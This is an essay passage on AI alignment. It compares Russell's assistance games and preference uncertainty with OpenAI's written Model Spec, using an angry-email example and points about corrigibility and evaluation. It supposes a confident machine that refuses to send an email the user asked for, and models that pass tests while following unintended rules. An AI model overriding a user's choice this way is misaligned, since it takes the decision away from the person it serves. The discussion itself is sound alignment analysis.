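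Russell replied that the objection applies only to systems based purely on deep learning. AlphaZero combines a trained network with an old-fashioned search through possible moves, and future systems might also have parts that people can program. Yudkowsky accepted that designers can give such a system a clear goal in an artificial world they fully understand. He doubted that this would carry over to the real world, where designers can score what a webcam shows but do not know how to direct the system at the actual paperclips in front of it.

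The Minecraft assistant represents uncertainty about preferences in a part of its network that outputs probabilities for each cell. Its designers could train that part because they had the true blueprint of every practice house. Nobody has an equivalent record of what people really want for training a general assistant.

The assistant also illustrates Shah's concern. The planning that used the goal probabilities was necessary only during training. When the researchers switched it off afterwards and let the network choose moves directly, the results were just as good. The finished network acts as if it were weighing possible houses, but good results on houses from the same collection cannot show whether it would do so on a very different task.

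### Written guidance as a substitute

Developers can also describe in words how a model should treat people's wishes, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, a public account of how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argued that models must understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. A new part of the spec explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

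This is close to Russell's idea that a request is evidence of a preference, but the guidance differs from an assistance game in what the model should do with its conclusions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who may later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise this and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually choose as a choice the user has already made. In an assistance game, a machine that was confident enough of the regret, and had nothing more to learn, would not send the email.

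Under the guidance, models should also support correction and shutdown regardless of how unsure they are. In that respect the instruction is closer to the designs that put shutdown first than to preference uncertainty. It would still apply to a fully updated machine, but would work only if the machine followed it.

The Model Spec is written in words and does not specify a learning rule. It contains no prior and no observation model, so how a model weighs a user's instruction against its context depends on what training has produced. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that OpenAI accepts that its current models do not yet fully follow the new version and is exploring training methods to help them absorb its principles. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) described OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec. Such tests can reveal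 a model that misreads people in the situations they include, but two models that pass may have learned different rules.

The choice of examples therefore matters. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations would support, so they do not teach a model what to do in hard cases. A model that always checks before sending an angry email may respect the user's right to decide, or it may only have learned that angry emails call for a warning.
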